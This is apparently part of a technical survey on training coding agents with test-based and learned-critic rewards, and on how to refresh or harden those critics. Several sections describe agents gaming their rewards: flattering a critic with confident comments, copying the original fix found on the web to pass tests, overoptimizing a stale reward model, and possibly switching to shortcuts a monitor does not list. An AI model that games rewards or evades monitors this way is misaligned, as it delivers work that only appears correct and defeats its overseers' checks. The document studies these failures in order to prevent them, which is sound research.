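When a task has tests, a trainer can use a hybrid reward, in which the test result separates passing patches from failing ones and the critic's score ranks patches with the same result. Shum and colleagues trained their best agent with such a reward. The test result limits the damage a bad critic can do. The extent depends on the reward formula and, less obviously, on how the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages.

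### Ranking every passing patch above every failing one

Shum and colleagues add the critic's score s to a base value that depends on how the attempt ended:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+s & \text{if the patch passes the tests}\\ s & \text{if it fails them}\\ -0.5+s & \text{if the agent does not finish}\end{cases}$$

The critic's score always lies between 0 and 1, so a passing patch gets a reward above 1 and a failing patch gets a reward below 1, however wrong the critic is. Unfinished attempts get less than 0.5, but one with a high score can still get a higher reward than a finished but failing patch with a low score.

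This guarantees the order of the rewards, but group-relative training also depends on the distances between them. In the `average_latency` example, the formula gives these results:

| Patch | Hybrid reward | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, critic only | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct length check | 1.70 | +1.41 | +0.22 | +1.29 |
| Swallowed exception | 0.35 | −0.71 | −1.32 | −1.14 |
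| Well-commented wrong check | 0.90 | −0.71 | +1.10 | −0.15 |

The hybrid no longer reinforces the well-commented wrong check, but it barely discourages it. If the agent had made a fourth attempt that failed and scored 0.10, the group's mean would drop to 0.76 and the wrong check's advantage would rise to +0.22. The update would then reinforce a failing patch even though the same group contained a correct one.

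Squeezing the critic's scores into a narrower range reduces this problem. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, did so for mathematics, where a rule-based checker accepts or rejects each answer. They rescale a reward model's scores separately for accepted and rejected answers:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}(1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if accepted}\\ -\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if rejected}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

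Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among attempts at the same problem with the same result. If α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. With these settings, the well-commented wrong check would get an advantage of −0.59, much closer to the −0.71 it gets from tests alone.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the hybrid reward averaged 62.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. Part of the gain came from a separate step that gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and without it the average was 60.8. A narrow range for the reward model's scores worked best when the checker was reliable, and a wider one worked best when many training problems had answers that were hard to check.

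### When every attempt fails

The critic cannot overrule a test in any of these formulas, but that protects only passing patches, so it has no effect when every attempt at a task fails. Suppose all four attempts at an issue fail and the critic scores them 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.31. Shum and colleagues' formula leaves those scores unchanged. Their mean is 0.16 and their standard deviation is about 0.087, so the advantages are −0.69, −0.46, −0.58 and +1.73.

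With tests alone as the reward, a single success among four attempts would also get +1.73. The update therefore reinforces the highest-scoring failure as strongly as it would reinforce a real fix. Reducing the critic's weight to a tenth gives no protection in these groups, because dividing all four scores by ten also divides their standard deviation by ten and leaves the advantages unchanged.

The rescaling used by Tao and colleagues doesn't help here either if training divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. Within an all-fail group, the rescaling only shifts and scales the scores, so it leaves the four advantages unchanged for any α.

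Shum and colleagues do divide by the standard deviation. They use large groups and remove the hardest tasks, which makes groups where every attempt fails rarer. But an agent that solves an issue 10% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts in about 19% of groups, and one that solves it 5% of the time will fail them all in about 44%. They don't report how many of these groups occurred.

A different way of computing advantages makes the size of the critic's scores matter again. The leave-one-out method subtracts the average reward of the other K − 1 attempts and does not divide by anything:

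$$A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

| Critic's score | Divided by standard deviation | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, scores divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.08 | −0.008 |
| 0.12 | −0.46 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| 0.11 | −0.58 | −0.07 | −0.007 |
| 0.31 | +1.73 | +0.20 | +0.020 |

When only one solution passes the tests, this method gives it an advantage of 1, five times that of the best failing solution in the example. Reducing the critic's weight now reduces the critic's effect.

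### An agent that ranks its own attempts

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use leave-one-out advantages in a method for repository agents called Behavioral Self-Rewarding. It has no separate critic. The model in training also acts as the judge, and it only ever compares attempts at the same task with the same test result. For each task:

1. The agent makes eight attempts, and the trainer runs the tests on each.
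2. The judge reads two attempts at a time, along with the issue and the reference patch. It picks the better one and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. For failed attempts, the instructions ask which made more progress toward the real bug.
3. The trainer fits a score to each attempt from these comparisons, sets scores near the average to zero, and rescales the rest to a number q between −1 and 1.
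4. A passing attempt earns 1 + a₁q, and a failing one earns a₀q.

The lowest reward for passing is 1 − a₁ and the highest for failing is a₀, so every passing attempt gets a higher reward than every failing one if a₀ + a₁ < 1. In the main runs a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so the judge ranked only the failing attempts.

The bound on a₀ limits the judge in all-fail groups because training does not divide by the standard deviation. The values of q in such a group add up to zero, so the largest possible advantage is 0.15 × 8/7, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for a lone success among eight attempts. If training did divide by the standard deviation, the bound would not limit the judge in these groups. For example, if one failure had q = 1, another had q = −1 and the rest had 0, the first would get an advantage of +2.0 for any positive a₀, not far below the +2.65 for a lone success.

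The limit slows exploitation but doesn't rule it out. If the critic scores the same bad habit highly in six all-fail groups, their combined effect on training can be about as large as that of one genuine success. The Adam optimizer, which many trainers use, also adjusts for the typical size of recent gradients, so small advantages would have more effect when successes are rare. Training also has no KL penalty to restrain the agent, because Wu and colleagues found that adding one lowered performance.

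A failed attempt can receive a small positive advantage even when another attempt in its group succeeds. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the group's average reward is 0.125, and the top-ranked failure may earn 0.15, for an advantage of about +0.03. Setting a₀ below 0.125 would prevent this.

These are the resolve rates, in percent, each averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with self-ranking | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with self-ranking |
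|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified range from 5 to 13 tasks out of 500. The three evaluation runs capture random variation in testing a finished agent but not in training it, so the individual differences are uncertain. However, they are all in the same direction, as are the results on a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The extra judging lengthened training by about 20%.

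To check whether the rankings mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced them with random bonuses of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter agent then resolved 30.9% of tasks, almost the same as the 31.0% with tests alone. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries was lower, at 42.8% compared with 45.0%. Breaking ties between failures at random therefore doesn't help. The control doesn't separate the benefit of the judge's own ability from the benefit of the reference patch.

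The judge is mediocre. Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had a stronger outside model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of the judge's comparisons. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where random choices would score about 0.5, and it declined late in training. The agent's resolve rate kept improving, so this was not yet overoptimization, but a longer run might have led to it.

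The judge is partly protected from the agent's narration because the trainer deletes the agent's private reasoning from the record and the judge's instructions are to ignore confidence and style. But the judge also receives a few statistics, including the number of commands run after the last edit, which an agent could raise by running pointless commands. The trained agent ran slightly more tests after editing (0.80 per attempt, compared with 0.75), but it also solved more issues, so there is no sign that the extra tests were pointless.

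### Paying a bonus only after the tests pass

A stricter design ignores the critic's score for any program that fails a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used this design to train a 7-billion-parameter model on single-file programming problems. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO, the name Masud and colleagues use. The reward model gives a score from 0 to 1 to the reasoning written before the program. A program that passes every test receives 1 plus this score, and any other program receives 0. Both kinds receive a further 1 for using the required format, but this bonus cancels out among attempts that all use it.

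Fan and colleagues also tried adding the reasoning score to every program's reward, whether or not the program passed. Among correctly formatted responses, this has the same form as Shum and colleagues' formula and gives the same guarantee about order. Even with real tests in the reward, the policy overoptimized the reasoning score, which rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Scaling the bonus by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as giving it only to programs that passed every test.

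With the strict gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and stayed moderate. If the plotted score counts failed programs as zero, though, its average could never exceed the pass rate, and part of the contrast would come from the way it is calculated. The benchmark results are easier to interpret:

| Reward | Average of nine scores | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
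|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Tests only | 54.9 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |
| Bonus after passing | 58.5 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 |

The reward model behind these gains was weak, preferring the good reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning. This kind of model stalled training when its score was always added to the reward, but was useful when the score counted only for programs that passed the tests.

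SWE-RM may be less vulnerable than this comparison suggests. It learned to predict whether a patch passes, so it should usually give failing patches low scores. Fan and colleagues' reward model instead learned to recognize well-written reasoning, which can accompany a broken program.

Even with the gate, the critic's scores determine the update when every attempt passes the tests. The update then discourages the correct program with the lowest-rated reasoning. It also puts direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, which creates the risk to monitoring described earlier.

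The gate removes any training signal from groups in which every attempt fails, and for repository agents that signal may be the more valuable part. When Wu and colleagues had the judge rank only failed attempts, the 14-billion-parameter agent reached 33.2%, compared with 32.0% when the judge ranked only successful attempts and 33.1% when it ranked both. Tao and colleagues likewise found that graded scores mattered more for rejected answers than for accepted ones. Fan and colleagues' model started out solving most of the easier programs, so it probably had many all-pass groups in which a bonus could help, whereas an agent that resolves a third of its issues has fewer.

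### Using the critic to choose training data

A trainer can also use the critic to guide the collection of trajectories and leave it out of the reward. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a ByteDance model as the judge. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and the judge picks which one to run based on four written criteria, such as whether the action is likely to produce useful information. The trainer keeps only the trajectories whose patches pass the tests, then fine-tunes the agent on 500 of them.

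| Data used for fine-tuning | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Passing trajectories, no judge | 36.6% |
| Judge picks from 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Judge picks from 5 actions | 42.6% |
| Judge picks from 3 five-step segments | 40.5% |

The judge was stronger than this agent, resolving 43% of the tasks itself. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an agent that started at 48.0%. Fine-tuning without the judge lowered its resolve rate to 46.8%, and fine-tuning with the judge raised it to 50.6%. They attribute the drop to normal fluctuation. If they are right, the 2.6-point gain over the starting agent could also be partly chance.

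Filtering limits exploitation mainly because it happens once. The agent copies the chosen trajectories and never searches for new ways to raise the judge's score. The selection itself can still be quite strong. By the best-of-n bound, picking from five actions shifts a single step by at most 0.81 nats, but over the 20 steps allowed during data collection the limit adds up to about 16 nats. If the judge favored confident comments, the agent would learn to write them from the trajectories that passed.

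The judge also sees the reference patch, so it may prefer an action that opens the right file by luck over one that searches for it methodically. Fine-tuning would then teach the agent to guess. The same could happen with Wu and colleagues' judge. Neither paper reports this effect, and both report that their agents ran tests more often after training.

The method is relatively safe, but the agent learns nothing from failed trajectories. The method also stops after one round, whereas reinforcement learning can keep improving an agent using its new attempts.

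### When the tests are wrong

All these designs rely more on the tests than on the critic, and one can object that tests are proxies too. The best evidence for this objection comes from the November 2026 version of Rajan's audit, described earlier. Rajan ran the patches from the audit's 873 passing trajectories alongside the reference fixes and found that 60.7% behaved differently from the fixes on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue described.

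The 19.4% is an upper bound on confirmed problems of this kind, not an error rate. No person labeled those 169 patches, but a model-based review classified 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, 18 as unclear, and 60 as wrong, or 6.9% of the total. A second model's review was harsher, and counting every patch that either review called wrong gives 10.5%.

In a second training set, from R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case from the issue and 5.4% were wrong. One wrong patch set a cookie for every subdomain when the user had asked for the opposite. Wu and colleagues took their training tasks from the same collection, so their test-based rewards probably contained some such errors.

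Tests still look much more trustworthy than current critics. About 22% of the patches the main SWE-World critic accepted were wrong according to the tests, roughly two to four times the rates Rajan found for tests, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. Test errors also tend to be specific to one task, so it is harder for an agent to learn a general habit of exploiting them, although some agents learn to cheat on tests.

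A critic can sometimes compensate for a weak test. Under the weaker `average_latency` test from earlier, the patch returning `None` also passes, so tests alone give it the same advantage as the correct patch, +0.71. With Shum and colleagues' formula, the correct patch earns 1.70 and the `None` patch 1.35, and their advantages become +1.17 and +0.10. Wu and colleagues' main setting loses this benefit because it treats all passing patches as equal.

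A hybrid that always ranks passing patches above failing ones cannot help when a test rejects a correct patch and accepts a wrong one, because the critic's score cannot reverse that order. Tao and colleagues' results suggest how much a checker's false rejections can hurt training. On problems whose answers were hard to check by rule, training with the checker alone gave 47.4, slightly below the 48.2 before reinforcement learning. The reward model alone gave 55.1 and the hybrid 56.8. When an unfair test fails every patch in a group, ranking them by the critic's score may be the only way to reinforce the correct one.

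Trainers can also repair the tests. Rajan's system wrote new tests for 324 wrong patches found in the first training set, and for 290 of them it produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. Running each new test on both patches was essential. In an earlier experiment, the reference fix failed 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result, and when a model was asked whether the new tests blocked the wrong patches, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the tests.

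## Retraining the critic as the agent changes

Better tests give a critic better labels, but even a critic trained on perfect labels can become less accurate as the agent changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains why this happens with chat models. As optimization changes the policy, more and more of its answers are unlike the ones the reward model was trained on.

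Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, one in 10,000 of a coding agent's patches replaces a crashing function with a constant. A training set of 20,000 trajectories from that agent then contains about two such patches, too few for the critic to learn to score them reliably. If the critic scores them too high, reinforcement learning can make them common while the critic has still been trained on only about two examples.

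The relationship between a familiar feature and working code can also change, as with the announcements of success discussed earlier. Suppose that at first, 70% of patches with a comment about edge cases work, so a score of 0.7 is right. Once the agent adds the comment to most of its patches, the success rate among patches with the comment might drop to 40%, but a critic that isn't retrained would still score them at about 0.7.

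Coste and colleagues reduced overoptimization with ensembles, but an ensemble of fixed critics goes stale too.

### A refresh cycle

The obvious remedy is to keep giving the critic new labels. One cycle could work like this:

1. Pause training after a set number of updates and collect attempts from the current agent. The latest rollouts will do.
2. Run the tests on some of them. A random sample shows how often the critic errs, and an extra sample of high-scoring attempts finds the errors that training is most likely to reinforce.
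3. Set some of the new labels aside and retrain the critic on the rest, together with the old ones. Without the old data, the critic might forget mistakes that the agent no longer makes, and the agent could then relearn them.
4. Use the labels set aside to check that the new critic ranks attempts at the same task better than the old one did.
5. Resume training with the new critic, either from the current agent or from an earlier checkpoint.

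In the `average_latency` example, the well-commented wrong check would fail the tests. If retraining lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.40 and left the other two scores unchanged, its advantage would fall from +1.10 to −0.54, and the correct patch's advantage would rise from +0.22 to +1.40.

The main drawback of retraining the critic is that it requires running tests, which the critic was supposed to replace. In a run with 100 updates and 1,000 attempts per update, testing every attempt would take 100,000 test runs. Testing 2,000 attempts after each of updates 20, 40, 60 and 80 takes only 8,000. The trainer still has to build working containers for the tested repositories, and repositories whose containers fail to build supply no new labels.

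Retraining a critic that reads whole trajectories also takes a lot of compute, and any errors in the tests carry over to the new labels. If a trainer has already tested an attempt, the result could serve directly as its reward, so a retrained critic is most useful for untested attempts.

### How many patches to test

A trainer can first run a smaller audit to see whether the critic needs retraining. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin E at 95% confidence, the required sample size is about

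$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

The main SWE-World critic accepted about 27% of wrong patches. Estimating a similar rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.05², or about 303 wrong patches. The trainer doesn't know which patches are wrong until the tests have run, so the audit has to include correct ones too. If 45% of the agent's patches are wrong, the audit needs about 670 test runs, which is less than 1% of the 100,000 attempts in the run above.

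If a second audit with 303 wrong patches found a rate of 37%, the increase would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. An increase to 32% would be only 1.4 standard errors, so the trainer could easily miss it. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would take four times as many patches.

The formula assumes that the patches are independent. Attempts at the same task often share a mistake, so testing one attempt at each of 670 tasks gives a more reliable estimate than testing 16 attempts at each of 42. A new exploit can also be too rare to noticeably change the overall rate. An exploit found in 1% of wrong patches would appear about three times among 303 such patches, with a 5% chance of not appearing at all. A separate sample of the highest-scoring patches would be more likely to include it.

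### Whose attempts the critic should learn from

If staleness is the problem, labels from the agent's own attempts should be the most useful. Shum and colleagues tested something close to this for repository critics. They trained critics on attempts by the agent being evaluated, by Claude Sonnet 4, or a mixture of the two, and evaluated them on two Qwen agents. "Best of 32" is the resolve rate when the critic chooses among 32 attempts.

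| Critic's training data | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUC | Max: ECE | Max: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own attempts | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude's attempts | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Training the critic on the mixture gave by far the lowest calibration error for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the smaller agent, while training on the agent's own attempts did so for Qwen3-Coder-Max. Using the agent's own attempts instead of Claude's hardly changed AUC, raising it by 0.007 for Flash and lowering it by 0.001 for Max. Using the mixture instead of the agent's own attempts raised AUC by about 0.02 for both. Variety in the training attempts seems to have helped more than an exact match with the agent.

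This was a one-off comparison with fixed agents, so it doesn't show how quickly a critic loses accuracy as the agent changes or whether retraining the critic along the way would help. CodeScaler's training data came closer to that kind of retraining, because its pairs came from an earlier training run of the same policy, but CodeScaler also stayed fixed once it became the reward.

Wolf and colleagues studied actual refresh cycles using small chat models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the reward model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters and optimized a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

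One study compared three ways of choosing the proxy reward model's training data in each round: only the newest labeled pairs, an equally large sample from all rounds, or all pairs so far. In the first round, the policy's true score became negative once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those distances with all three choices. Using only the newest pairs gave the fourth proxy no more data than the first, so much of the improvement must have come from labeling a more recent policy's answers.

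Pooling all the pairs worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, though part of its advantage probably came from up to four times as much data. Averaging the scores or weights of the old and new proxies did no better than using the newest proxy alone. With larger, 160-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved considerably and approached the results of pooling.

Retraining the proxy reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Most methods gained little after the third round, and in every round the proxy's scores diverged again from the large model's as the policy moved further away.

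### Whether the agent should start over

Retraining the critic may not undo what the agent has already learned. In most of the experiments just described, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from its original checkpoint in every round, which was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The policy's outputs had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

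In another experiment, each round started from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights. Average results improved steadily, but the policies that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

A full restart takes a lot of compute for a repository agent, because each attempt can take dozens of steps. It would also discard any useful skills learned along with the bad habits. Returning to a checkpoint from before the critic's false positive rate began to rise might be a reasonable compromise, but it requires regular audits. Wolf and colleagues' policy was tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether a larger coding agent would be as hard to repair.

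### Updating the critic at every step

Training the critic and the policy together leaves less time for the critic to become outdated. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, with a reward model that receives both the response and a reference answer. After each policy update, they trained the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The correct responses came from the current policy and had passed a rule-based checker. An assistant model made the incorrect ones by rewriting a correct response so that it reached a wrong answer.

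The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted (96%) were correct, although it accepted only 63% of all correct responses.

These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
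| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The published average for Qwen with the fixed reward model is 38.91, but the five scores in the same table row average 29.2. Both averages are far below the starting model's.

Hong and colleagues' plots of reward and true accuracy for Qwen show clear overoptimization of the fixed reward model. Around step 120, its reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated reward model, reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

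On a separate benchmark, the fixed reward model was 89.4% accurate, and the updated one stayed around 89.7% throughout training. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore did not predict that training with one of the models would ruin the policy.

It is less clear why the updates worked. The incorrect responses contained errors that the assistant model had introduced, not the tricks that the policy used to exploit the reward model. Perhaps no trick worked for long because the reward model kept changing. A control that updated the reward model on pairs from the starting policy would help separate this effect from the value of fresh data. The lead over the rule-based checker was also only about half a point, and joint training still needed that checker at every step.

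For code, Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a coder and a critic together on the same tested attempts. The critic predicts whether each program passes and explains likely failures. Its influence on the coder's advantage depends on how well it agrees with the tests:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

A is the advantage from the tests, S is the critic's score standardized within the group, and ρ is the rank correlation between scores and test results in that group. The weight α was 0.5. In the `average_latency` example, the critic ranks the correct patch above one wrong patch and below the other, so ρ is 0 and the critic has no effect. When every attempt fails, ρ is undefined, so the critic presumably has no effect there either, even though the tests alone provide no training signal in those groups.

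The closest thing to a test of retraining the critic is a comparison of joint training with a staged version that trained the critic first and then the coder.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average of six programming benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 44.9% | 14.6% |
| Critic first, then coder | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Joint, with ρ fixed at 1 | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Joint, with ρ calculated for each group | 48.3% | 18.3% |

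Joint training gained 2.1 points over staged training on the programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 repository tasks, it gained 2.4 points, or about seven tasks. Some of the gain may come from having a better critic after training, because the finished system also uses it to rank candidate programs and suggest corrections. The critic improved alongside the coder during joint training, as the correlation between its scores and test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71.

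Cao and He saw no reward hacking, but they tested every attempt in training and used the critic only to supplement the test results. Their experiment therefore suggests that retraining the critic improves a hybrid reward. It doesn't show how a retrained critic would perform as the only reward, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a repository agent.

### Looking for errors before training exploits them

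A trainer can also search for a critic's weaknesses before the agent finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate chat model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The disagreement suggests the high score is a mistake. They paired about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary, better responses, added the pairs to the original data, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

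The search found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to responses without punctuation. In 79% to 100% of the pairs they judged, human evaluators agreed that the attack had produced a worse response that scored higher.

Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. In a setup with a gold reward model, their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit was a later and milder decline. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because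 the examples were too similar.

Like an ensemble, the method can't detect errors that both reward models share. For code, tests could replace the second reward model, and the attacker would look for patches that the critic scores highly but that fail the tests. This would also find the shared errors, but each candidate patch would need a test run. The attacker might also find weaknesses that the agent would never have reached during training.

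Another option is to apply the same idea to the tests. *EvolveCoder* (2026) describes a set of programming problems whose tests were adversarially refined over repeated rounds, and reports more stable training and better results on several benchmarks. This approach doesn't need a critic, but it requires running the code from every attempt.

### A list of shortcuts that grows during training

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed account of updating a reward system for repository agents. The base reward was a test result, and the updates changed a monitor that looks for illegitimate ways of passing, such as searching the web for the original fix and copying it. In one review of training trajectories, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so a test-based reward would tend to reinforce this behavior.

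The monitor uses a list of patterns. Each one specifies the evidence to look for in a trajectory, such as a visit to a page showing the merged patch, the information it might leak, and the response. When a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, the trainer applies a penalty. After each training interval, the list is updated in three steps:

1. The trainer samples trajectories from the current agent, with priority for those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
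2. A reviewing agent inspects them for new kinds of shortcut.
3. The trainer adds the recurring ones to the list and uses the new list in the next interval.

The Qwen Team counted a success as clean if the patch passed the tests without triggering the monitor. The last two columns below add clean successes and those obtained through monitored shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
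|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

On average, successes through monitored shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Some of the 20-point gain in clean successes may therefore come from tasks that the unmonitored agent could have solved properly but solved with a shortcut, rather than from improved ability.

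The monitor's list of shortcuts was also used to measure the monitor's success. A solution that uses an unlisted shortcut counts as a clean success, so an agent that switched to unlisted shortcuts would look better than it was. Independent reviewers who had not seen the list could check for this. The comparison was with a run that had no monitor, so it doesn't show how much updating the list contributed. A run with the initial list frozen would have isolated that effect.

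This method would be harder to apply to a learned critic. When an agent visits the original pull request, the command log clearly records it, whereas the only signs that a patch exploits a critic may be a confidently worded comment and a wrong condition. A reviewer would usually need to run the code to notice the problem.

### Whether every fixed reward eventually fails

From these and other experiments, the Qwen Team conclude that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". They argue that people can't fully specify what they want, so every reward is an approximation, and a stronger agent finds more of the places where the approximation is wrong. A reward can also stop being useful even when the agent doesn't exploit it. If an agent passes every test, or an evaluator designed for weaker agents can't distinguish good solutions from excellent ones,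 all attempts get similar scores, which provide little signal for training.

The experiments support the weaker claim that one particular reward failed. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean successes fell sharply. But none of the experiments compared a fixed reward with an updated version of it over a long run. The paper lists training the evaluator alongside the agent as future work.

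One argument for retraining the critic relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. The theorem rules out a perfect general checker, even one that someone updates every week. It also doesn't mean that a given agent will find a given checker's errors. For a task with a complete formal specification, a fixed proof checker could remain reliable however capable the agent became, although the agent might eventually run out of tasks to learn from.

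How long a fixed reward stays useful seems to depend on its quality and on how hard training optimizes against it. SWE-RM lasted about 100 steps and CodeScaler 250 without obvious damage, while the fixed mathematics reward model failed after about 120 steps.

Updates can also make an evaluator worse. The Qwen Team repeatedly revised the instructions for an evaluator of agents that write whole repositories, to correct faults such as judging code without running it. The evaluator picked the best of up to four repositories on 57.9% of tasks with the first numbered version of the instructions and 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth version added more detailed rules, and the share fell to 59.6%. A trainer therefore needs to check each updated evaluator on fresh labels before using it as a reward.

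### Labels from users

Everyday use of a coding agent produces new evidence about its work, including in repositories that no trainer could build. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics on such evidence from OpenHands, an open coding agent. They divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the end of the agent's work on it. They measured success by whether the resulting code change was merged and by what fraction of the agent's code survived in the merged version.

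Only 6% of segments had a merge label, and only 4% had a survival label. To use the segments without these labels, the researchers had a language model mark each segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. They then trained the critic to predict both these features and success.

Critics trained only on benchmark trajectories did no better than chance at predicting whether code from real use would be merged (AUC 0.48) or survive (AUC 0.45). The best critic trained on user data reached 0.69 for survival. The benchmark critics learned from only 4,238 trajectories, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap, but passing tests is also a different goal from writing code that people keep.

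The experiment also shows that a critic can fail when the agent changes. A critic trained on survival without the 24 features raised the success rate by 7.0 points over random choice when choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it by 8.1 points with attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. A critic trained with the features raised the rate by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 points for Opus. These figures cover only tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

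Wang and colleagues used their critics for selection and to choose fine-tuning data, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on segments chosen by the critic raised an agent's resolve rate from 46.6% to 47.8%, while fine-tuning on segments whose code had fully survived raised it to 50.4%. Real outcomes were more useful for choosing the data than the critic's predictions of them, but few segments have real outcomes.

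Refreshing a critic with user labels would be slow. A merge can come days after the agent finishes, and users never see most of the attempts made during reinforcement learning, so the labels would be for code written by an older agent. The labels are also noisy. Code may survive because nobody noticed a bug, and a user may remove correct code after changing their mind about a feature.

The Qwen Team argue against turning user feedback into a fixed reward model. Users want many different things and often don't say exactly what, so a reward model would capture only a simplified version of their wishes, and a stronger agent would exploit what it left out. The team instead trained directly on feedback from about 125,000 trajectories of professional engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labeled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative, and training then raised the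 probability of responses users had approved and lowered that of responses they had rejected.

This raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Because the agent learned from a fixed set of past responses, it could not search for new ones that would earn undeserved approval. But the Qwen Team did not train a reward model on the same feedback for comparison, so their argument against using one is untested. Their objection is also to a fixed reward model, and would apply less strongly to one they kept retraining on users' reactions to the latest agent.
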